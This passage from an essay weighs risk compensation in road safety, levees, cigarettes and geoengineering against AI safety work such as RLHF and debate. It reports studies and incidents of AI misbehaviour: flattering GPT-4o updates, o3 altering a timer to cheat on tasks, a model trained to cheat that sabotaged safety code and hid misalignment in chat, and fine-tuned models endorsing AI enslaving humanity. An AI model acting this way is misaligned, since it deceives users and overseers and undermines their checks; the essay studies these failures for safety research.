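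Suppose B is the fall in deaths that a safety measure would bring if everybody behaved as before, and A is the fall that actually happens. The share of the benefit that changed behaviour cancels is

offset share = 1 − A/B

If engineers expect a device to prevent 1,000 deaths a year and it prevents 700, the offset share is 30%. A measure has no net effect at 100% and does harm above that. In the earlier model of a company deciding whether to deploy, the technique would have lowered total risk by 2.4 percentage points if the company had not reacted. The strong reaction added 4.2 points, an offset share of 175%.

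Evidence that people take more risks is therefore not enough to show that a measure is harmful. The calculation also depends on B, which is an estimate. If the engineers who made it were too optimistic, the formula counts their error as reckless driving. To avoid this, careful researchers look directly for changes in behaviour, or for extra deaths among people the device cannot protect, such as pedestrians.

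### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that about 20% more people would have died on the roads without such features. The economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of deaths with the number he would have expected from earlier trends and economic conditions. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which means an offset share of about 100%. He thought the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more deaths among people outside them. He was more guarded about the cause, and in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*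 (1975) he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

Peltzman's method required a guess about how many people would have died without the rules, and a small error in that guess could hide a real benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found substantially fewer deaths among car occupants. Robertson later examined 236,000 vehicles involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, allowing for each vehicle's type and age. Cars that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) estimates a total of about 37,000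 fewer deaths. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers still believed that safer cars had led to more dangerous driving and saved no lives.

Seat belt laws later provided a better test. Cohen and Einav's 2003 paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so in a simple comparison between states, more belt use goes with more deaths both inside and outside cars. But states passed their laws at different times, mostly for political reasons, which let Cohen and Einav isolate the changes in belt use that came from the laws. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Where police could fine only drivers they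 had stopped for something else, use rose by about 11 points.

Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly, so Cohen and Einav found no significant support for Peltzman's theory. Taken literally, their estimates imply that extra deaths outside cars cancelled about 13% of the lives saved inside them. Allowing for statistical error in the number of deaths outside cars raises this to about 40% at most. The number saved inside cars already reflects any crashes that belted drivers caused by driving carelessly.

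This study also shows how easy it is to overestimate the offset. The federal government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. With these figures, the formula gives an offset share between 46% and 73%, but Cohen and Einav attribute the gap between the two estimates to the government's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of ordinary traffic.

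One result did fit Peltzman's theory. When Cohen and Einav compared deaths directly with the laws, they found about 9% more deaths among people outside cars in states that had started with the stricter kind of law. They could not explain this, and it disappeared when they specified the model differently. Even at face value, it would not make the laws harmful. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so a 9% rise is about 440 deaths. The same laws were associated with about 6% fewer deaths among occupants, or roughly 2,100 out of 35,000 a year.

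Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. The stricter laws were still associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths, and the puzzling rise in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant. However, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis showed significantly more deaths outside cars after a state had tightened an existing law. Some compensation may therefore be real, but the offset share for seat belts is almost certainly well below 100%. Economists needed about three decades to establish this, even with data on tens of thousands of deaths a year.

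### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on test tracks, and one analysis predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. The two groups crashed about equally often, though in different ways. The similar accident rates suggest an offset share near 100%. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also studied how the drivers behaved and what they thought, and identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment makes the study better evidence than most on this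 subject, but one city's taxis may not have enough accidents to distinguish a complete offset from a large one.

American crash data later showed a similar pattern. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, cite an analysis in which anti-lock brakes reduced fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads by 24%. Fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%, which almost cancelled the benefit.

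The team measured cars' speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and used number plates to look up whether each car had anti-lock brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not significant. The team concluded that drivers were not compensating, but speed data alone can't establish that, because drivers could also compensate by following the next car more closely or paying less attention.

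Other studies cited by Mazzae and colleagues suggest when compensation is likely. On a test track, drivers went faster with anti-lock brakes if they had practised emergency stops with them, but not if someone had only explained the benefits. In a national survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their cars had anti-lock brakes. People cannot respond to a safety feature they don't know about, and they seem to respond most to one they have felt working.

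The pattern of deaths also makes reckless driving a doubtful explanation. *The antilock braking system anomaly*, by Harless and Hoffer, reports that for certain 1992 General Motors cars with anti-lock brakes, fewer pedestrians and people in other vehicles died in crashes with them, but the cars' own occupants became more likely to die. Reckless drivers would normally endanger both groups. In a survey by TRL, a British transport research organisation, older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes had more accidents, which may mean that they could not use the brakes properly. Whatever its cause, the extra risk to occupants had fallen markedly by 1996 to 1998.

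Reviews differ in how much importance they give to risk compensation. A 2006 review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road safety research centre, concluded that researchers had demonstrated it for several road safety measures and that it sometimes offsets the intended benefit. In 2020 Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau reviewed evidence on a wider range of measures, including bicycle helmets, HIV prevention and vaccination against a virus that causes cervical cancer. They found little evidence that such measures lead people to take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. They argued that belief in risk compensation was the greater danger to public health, because it could delay useful measures.

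### Building behind levees

Levees, the banks that keep rivers off their flood plains, make floods rarer, which encourages people to build on land that can still flood. They are closer than cars to the comparison Collman wanted, because those who react to them are builders and officials rather than drivers.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levees. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades. However, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* compared thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use data and found that towns grew faster after a levee was built in some counties and more slowly in others.

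Even a 50% increase in building need not make a levee harmful. Suppose property worth $100 million floods once in 50 years on average and each flood destroys all of it. The expected loss is $2 million a year. A levee that reduces the frequency to once in 200 years lowers this to $0.5 million. If people then add 50% more property, the expected loss rises to $0.75 million, so the offset share is only 17%. Property would have to more than quadruple for the levee to do more harm than good. Total property would also probably grow more slowly than in this example, because Georgic and Klaiber measured the rate of new building, not the total amount.

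A levee may also make the floods that get past it more damaging. Nicholas Pinter and his colleagues at UC Davis modelled floods of four sizes along the Mississippi, up to one expected every 400 years, with and without levees. The levees often prevented damage, but Space Daily's *Behind the levees* (2016) reported that when one failed or the river rose over it, the long-term damage could be far worse than if it had never existed. If a flood behind the levee in the example did twice as much damage per dollar of property, the expected loss would be $1.5 million a year, and two-thirds of the $1.5 million reduction originally expected from the levee would be lost. The levee would still reduce the average loss, but a single flood would now cost $300 million instead of $100 million.

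Government rules widen the gap between perceived and actual risk. The Federal Emergency Management Agency accredits levees that meet its standard and leaves the land behind them off its flood hazard maps, officially treating a low risk as no risk. In Olivehurst, California, homeowners no longer had to buy flood insurance once the levees were recertified, and the town grew quickly despite a history of flooding. The people who profit from building there may also have sold the houses long before the next flood.

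Experience corrects this error slowly. If a flood comes every 200 years on average, an owner has about a 14% chance of seeing one during a 30-year mortgage. Most owners will therefore repay their loans without learning they were in danger, and each year without a flood will make the levee look more reliable than it is.

### Filtered and "light" cigarettes

Cigarettes are a worse case of risk compensation. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, American tobacco companies promoted filtered brands, and later "light" ones with tiny air holes in the filter. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission tested each brand's tar and nicotine with a smoking machine. By the 1990s the average tar rating was about a third of its 1950s level, so smokers had official numbers that seemed to show a large improvement.

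But smokers wanted their usual amount of nicotine, so they drew harder, took more puffs and covered the air holes with their fingers, none of which the machine did. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence and concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. If the expected benefit is the fall in tar ratings, the offset share was about 100%. It may have been higher, since some people switched to light cigarettes who might otherwise have quit. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that the design changes had increased smokers' risk of one kind of lung cancer.

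The false belief lasted for about half a century. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, and until the deaths accumulated, the machine's readings were the main evidence. American companies could use words such as "light" on their packets until 2010.

This is the example that should worry people who develop recipes for safe AI, because a measurement improved steadily while the danger it was supposed to measure did not fall. It resembles Collman's fear that researchers will adjust a method until it passes the available tests. But a US federal court found in 2006 that the companies had known about compensation and concealed it, unlike alignment researchers who publish the flaws in their own methods.

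### Research on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove greenhouse gases. Critics fear that merely studying it will weaken support for cutting emissions. This is close to the worry about recipe research, because in both cases the research could do harm even if the technique is not in use.

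In a 2016 study of more than 650 people in Germany, Christine Merk and colleagues told some participants about injecting aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet, then gave everyone a chance to spend money on reducing emissions. Those told about the technique spent more. Perhaps they concluded that climate change must be serious if scientists were considering something so drastic. An AI safety technique can raise perceived risk in the same way, for example when an experiment on debate reveals a model impersonating its judge.

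How geoengineering is described matters, though. In a 2019 American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, people who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and were less willing to support emissions cuts. Presenting it as a partial solution was less likely to have this effect. Both experiments measured the public's immediate reactions, and neither shows how a government would respond if cutting emissions became politically difficult. Nobody has deployed the technique on a large scale, so people have no experience that could correct a mistaken belief in it.

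### Which cases tell us about AI

The evidence on seat belts supports Shah's presumption that safety work helps. People have had half a century to show that seat belts made the roads more dangerous, and the best studies indicate that they saved many lives. Collman claims only that we can learn almost nothing about AI from such cases, and has never claimed that seat belts did harm.

He does not reject comparisons altogether. He wants people to look at a variety of cases, but thinks they rely too readily on the best one they can find, even if it is bad. He considers other fields a much more reasonable guide to moderate disasters caused by misuse of AI. People don't fully understand pathogens either, but he thinks they differ from AI because no single pathogen has such general abilities. Shah argues that reasoning from first principles is often worse than a poor comparison. He replies that such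 reasoning can be the only way to make a useful prediction, even if most of it is terrible.

These cases suggest when risk compensation is likely to offset much of a safety gain. Drivers take more risks with brakes they have felt working. Builders put up more in a risky area when an official map permits it because the risk has fallen, and they lose little if they are wrong. Smokers kept believing that light cigarettes were safer because an official test gave reassuring results and the harm took decades to appear. Some of these conditions could easily arise with AI. A company that passes a safety evaluation may gain permission to release a model, most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no share in the company's profits, and a dangerous flaw may not appear in ordinary use.

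These conditions do not apply equally to all recipe research. Debate used in routine training is like a stronger windscreen in a car that people were going to drive anyway. A safety case that is used to get permission for a release is more like a levee, because it can lead people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

Even then, Collman's argument needs a reaction large enough to outweigh the safety improvement. Levees can attract a lot of building and still reduce the expected damage. Cigarettes come closest to an offset above 100%, largely because the supposed improvement was never real. In a separate discussion, one defender of safety research limits the favourable presumption to work intended to solve actual safety problems, rather than work that makes a product look safe. That limit is sensible, but a well-intentioned test can still measure the wrong thing.

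In most of these fields people could eventually correct their mistakes, which may be impossible after an AI catastrophe. Peltzman's critics could count deaths, brake designers and drivers had years to improve, and the cigarette labels were eventually dropped. An offset share is an average over many outcomes, and the data would not include the catastrophe that matters most here. Shah's presumption is still a reasonable starting point for a technique that removes real failures. The presumption is much weaker for a technique whose main effect would be to get a dangerous system approved, because that error might last until the harm had happened, as it did with cigarettes.

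## Techniques that make AI more useful as well as safer

A safety technique can add to the danger by making a model behave better, which makes it easier to sell. The revenue pays for larger models, and the success attracts competitors. Unlike risk compensation, this can happen even if nobody feels safer. RLHF is the standard example of this effect. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

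### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet. If someone asks such a model a question, it may answer or write more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate good answers that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then they have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer.

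Next, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a few tens of thousands of human comparisons can guide much more training.

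The reward model makes mistakes, especially about answers unlike any that people rated, and enough training will lead the language model to exploit them. Developers therefore usually maximise

r(answer) − β · ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model, but it cannot correct the raters' errors. If an answer fools the raters, a reward model that accurately predicts their judgments will give it a high score.

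### From a research project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he recalls that most machine learning researchers he had talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He hoped a working version would change that. He first considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In that project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

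An early attempt with language models looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models, and the team finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

In 2022 OpenAI reported the results of using RLHF on GPT-3, its large language model from 2020. Raters preferred the trained version to the original about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original's prompt included examples of what to do. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Training the large version this way took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had required, which made RLHF attractive to a company with a product to sell.

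ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method for conversation. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. UBS analysts could not recall a faster rise in twenty years of following the internet.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano still thought the early work had been worthwhile. He argued that people cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions. A warning that RLHF will eventually fail persuades few people if nobody has tried it, and researchers learn more about its failures from a working system than from arguments. Debate uses the same methods, since it also learns a reward from an expensive judge. He thought debate was a plausible way to align systems somewhat more capable than people.

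Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment supports the link between RLHF and debate, because it trained debaters by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores. But Christiano himself gave the best reason to doubt that the early work on RLHF was urgent. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that suit small models.

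In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai doubts this link and also questions how promising the existing methods for supervising more capable AI are. The debate experiments address some of his doubt about the link, but they have not shown that the methods work where nobody can check the answers.

Christiano also denied that RLHF had sped up AI very much. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to be small, because they are a small share of the people working on AI and are not trying to accelerate it. He thought training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well commercially. He said that trying to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

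He also expected a rush to follow a delay. People would underestimate what AI could do, then invest heavily once they noticed their mistake, and spending would grow faster because it started from a lower level. He thought most of the useful safety work would happen once researchers had systems that were close to dangerous, so he wanted progress in that period to be gradual. In his view, these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

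In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger expects a much larger jump once companies stop waiting for people. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI that is fed its own output directly needs only milliseconds. Progress could therefore leap ahead even if spending had grown gradually. If he is right, avoiding a rush of investment would not secure the gradual period that Christiano wants.

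### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top ten. He estimated that the work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

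A commenter on the post thought this was far too low. The commenter argued that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at least half of its impact came from RLHF. Christiano attributed the impact mainly to a free, convenient chat interface and to public ignorance of how good language models had already become. He expected that the release of GPT-4 would have corrected that ignorance anyway.

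Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was a rise of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that much of the new money would go directly into building general AI and that the race to build it would also speed up progress.

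These are guesses, and neither person had a model that could settle the question. But even the highest guess is less than four months, for a product whose success was only partly due to RLHF.

The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which period is shortened. Christiano pointed out that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week from that period matters little, even if the public wakes up to AI a week earlier and everything afterwards moves forward by a week. A race would be worse because it also shortens the time between the public waking up to AI and the arrival of dangerous systems, when far more people are working on safety. The critic worried most about a race, and thought regulation would be much harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to AI. Another commenter expected large companies to welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors.

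Within weeks, the critic took Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as new evidence because it had threatened and insulted users after its release. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and the critic considered the result commercially unviable. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The evidence is weak because it rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

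One suggestion in that discussion seems right, though. RLHF may improve good answers only modestly while doing more to prevent bad ones, and a company's decision to release a model depends heavily on the bad ones. If so, the same change in behaviour provides both the safety benefit and the commercial benefit, and researchers could not have produced one without the other.

### Whether somebody else would have done it

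Christiano never thought the world could have avoided RLHF. He was confident that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if Christiano had warned him about the commercial effect. The critic added that, apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, no other leading developer had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT.

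In the 2024 exchange, Shah agreed with Christiano on this point. He thought something like RLHF and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, was always going to happen sooner or later. This is very plausible, because companies whose language models ignored instructions had an obvious reason to train them on what customers liked.

Another commenter tried to use this against Christiano, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most science matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

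Suppose the early work brought RLHF forward by a year and powerful AI forward by four weeks. Researchers who need RLHF-trained models would then have 48 more weeks to study them before powerful AI arrives, while everyone else working on safety would have four weeks less. This is a good trade if most of the valuable work needs such models, but not if the neglected problems are philosophical, as Dai believes. The trade is also worse if the models are still too small for the next step, as they were for debate.

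Christiano thought there was a better case that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train language models in the first place. Amodei has confirmed a colleague's account that a safety team he started at OpenAI worked on scaling, partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Larger models were also more useful for studying RLHF. But the main ideas had other origins. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of network these models use, and Christiano said Alec Radford's work on pre-training at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment.

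### Whether RLHF makes hidden problems worse

Wentworth's complaint that RLHF makes illegible problems worse would still apply even if RLHF had not sped anything up. Raters penalise the errors they notice. Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers in a thousand, of which 60 are obviously bad and 40 look fine. If training reduces the obvious ones to 5 and leaves the rest alone, the total falls to 45, but the share that look fine rises from 40% to 89%. There would be fewer failures, but people would be less likely to notice any given one. Hidden failures would become more common only if training also raised the number of bad answers that look fine above 40.

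Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models more convincing without making them much more accurate. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models on reading comprehension and programming, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models barely improved at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming.

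Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. The model had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial had liked it. A few expert testers found it slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

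The company's tests did not detect the failure, but almost everyone noticed it once the model was in use. Milder flattery may last much longer because people enjoy it. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, so customer pressure is unlikely to eliminate this fault.

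RLHF is less clearly to blame for reward hacking in deployed models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case it altered the timer so that its program would always seem fast. Models probably learn such tricks mainly from tasks that a computer grades without human ratings.

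An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 supports Wentworth more directly. The company gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Claude's real training. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways nobody had trained, attempting to sabotage the code of a safety project in 12% of trials. Anthropic then applied RLHF using ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when working as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

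Using more varied prompts for RLHF helped, so the trouble came partly from applying it too narrowly. A commenter on Christiano's post also noted that Anthropic had earlier found much the same worrying behaviours in large models trained without RLHF.

Christiano responded to the objection that RLHF covers up problems by arguing that researchers can still train models without it, or give models a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. DeepMind took the second approach in 2026 when it weakened the judge in its debates. Christiano also thought that companies without RLHF would hide the symptoms with cruder fixes, and that it was unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force them to find deep fixes.

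The evidence supports a narrower version of Wentworth's claim. RLHF can make the remaining failures harder to notice, and it sometimes makes a model more misleading, especially when developers reward whatever users like. Nobody has shown that today's models would be safer overall if companies had relied on imitation instead.

### Krueger's ditch

Companies would still have a reason to release such models even if everybody knew about the remaining failures. Krueger's "ditch of danger" lies between badly aligned systems, which are not worth deploying because they do little that customers want, and trustworthy ones, which can be deployed safely. A system in the ditch does many useful things imperfectly, in ways its developer does not understand, and companies can make a great deal of money by deploying it.

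Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $500 trillion, and the company that caused it would lose everything it owns, worth $500 billion, or a thousandth of the harm. The company can release one of three versions of a system, and it knows exactly how risky each one is.

| Version | Profit if released | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | World's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
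| Badly aligned | −$1 billion | 2% | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Partly aligned | $10 billion | 1% | $5 billion | $5 trillion |
| Trustworthy | $12 billion | 0.001% | $5 million | $5 billion |

The company will not release the badly aligned version, because it would lose money even without a catastrophe. If a new technique turns it into the partly aligned version, the system is half as dangerous, but the company now expects to gain $5 billion from a release, so it releases the system. This raises the risk to the world from zero to 1%. Even if customers gained a hundred times as much as the company, their benefit would be $1 trillion, a fifth of the expected harm.

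In general, for a release with profit v, chance of catastrophe p, total harm H and company share s, the company gains by going ahead when

v > p·s·H

while the world as a whole loses if p·H is greater than everyone's combined gain. The smaller s is, the wider the ditch. Making the company pay for more of the risk it imposes would narrow it.

In the earlier model of a company's decision, a technique reduces the risk if the company was going to sell the system anyway and the technique doesn't also lead it to sell something more powerful. This now applies to chatbots, which companies have sold for years, so making them more honest is unlikely to bring a new kind of product to market. That concern is stronger for systems that customers don't yet trust, such as an AI that could run a business or a laboratory without supervision, because a modest gain in reliability could create a market for them.

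### Debate and guaranteed safe AI as products

Debate's early results had little commercial value. The mixed gains that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 would not have persuaded a company to change how it trains its models. But a company would highly value the steadier accuracy in the 2026 experiment in subjects such as law or business strategy, where it has no answer key. The trained model can also answer without holding a debate, so customers would not have to pay for the extra computation.

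Debate therefore has much the same problem as RLHF. If it works where its inventors most want it to, it will make general-purpose models more useful and so more profitable. For the same reason, companies would probably have developed a simple version themselves. They already use AI judges, and adding a critic to an easily fooled judge is an obvious improvement. They have less reason to work out how an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument, or to check whether a model is avoiding certain arguments during training, unless these problems start to affect their products.

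Guaranteed safe AI has a sharper divide between commercially useful work and the rest. Companies will pay for software that comes with a proof of correctness, and Dalrymple expects that they may also use the same tools to train general models to reason better. Google DeepMind was already training AI on formal mathematics by 2024, which did not require a gatekeeper. ARIA's decision to leave the machine learning to frontier developers suggests that companies would have done much of the commercially useful work anyway.

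Commercial incentives would probably not produce a comprehensive safety specification. A verifier that rejects most of an AI adviser's suggestions is a poor product, and no single company would gain much from writing down what all of humanity considers acceptable. Such work has little commercial spillover and is unlikely to happen unless somebody pays for it out of concern for safety. Collman's favourite part of the programme is therefore also one of the least likely to do harm by making AI more useful, although this doesn't guarantee that it would do any good.

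Krueger dislikes the phrase "alignment tax", the usual name for the money or performance a developer gives up for safety, because it suggests that a developer can pay once and then have an aligned system. Much of the expense comes from finding out whether a system is safe, and customers see little of that work. They can tell within a day whether a coding assistant follows instructions, but not whether its developer looked for sabotage that appears only in rare cases. A researcher who wants to avoid helping sales or duplicating what companies will do anyway has good reason to work on detecting such sabotage.

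## What developers do when a problem is found or fixed

Finding a fault in an AI system makes people safer only if somebody acts on it. A developer can remove the fault, withhold the system or carry on as before. Companies did all of these in 2025 and 2026, which gives a short record to compare with what Collman and Dai predicted.

### Models with deliberate flaws

Researchers who study a flaw in a model organism know how it got there because they introduced it themselves. They can change one thing in the training and see whether the flaw still appears, which is rarely possible with a flaw found in a finished product.

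In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers containing undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never did. In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same faulty code, but the users had asked for it for a computer security class, and that model almost never gave misaligned answers. The misalignment therefore depended on the code being harmful to a user who had not asked for it, and not only on the code being faulty.

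In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested whether the fine-tuning had only worn away GPT-4o's safety training, using a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow ways, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model, linked to morally bad characters, that helped predict which models would become misaligned. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

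Model organisms can also show what a remedy does to a model that already has a fault. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details of the prompt change. In 2025 a team that included Shah reported that it helps stop jailbreaks and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani applied consistency training to several model organisms. The training suppressed reward hacking but made sycophantic models more sycophantic. Africa and Mani advise developers to run safety tests after such training as well as before.

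A remedy that works on fairly well-behaved models can strengthen a fault in others, which is a good argument for problem-finding research. But a flaw that researchers deliberately introduce may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself, so experiments with such flaws are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it will.

### The worry about patches

Collman worried that researchers would fix the concrete problems they found and leave the causes in place, but he still thought that finding a thousand ways not to build an AI was part of a good process. He wanted researchers to understand the fundamental problems as well as possible and to have enough clear examples to convince decision-makers that caution was necessary. He thought people were in most danger when a problem was serious and nobody could give a clear example of it.

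A developer who read only Betley's result on GPT-4o could patch the problem by removing insecure code from the training data. The model would no longer learn bad behaviour from that source, but it could still learn to behave badly in general from another narrow set of bad examples. OpenAI's researchers got the same effect from other kinds of incorrect answers. If the developer understood the internal pattern behind the effect, they could watch for it whatever the data contained.

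Developers find it hard to tell whether a fix has removed the cause of a problem or only the behaviour that prompted the work, because that behaviour disappears in both cases. The usual test is whether the improvement carries over to situations they didn't use when designing the fix.

### Ten failures and an automated fix

In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. Anthropic published a larger test in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures to work on: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

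For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results, but they could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate monitor read their code before it ran.

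Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the training, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that leaves any benchmark unchanged scores zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

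The agents found a working method for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had not encountered, and all ten still beat the untrained model. The methods also helped with almost every failure when tested with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

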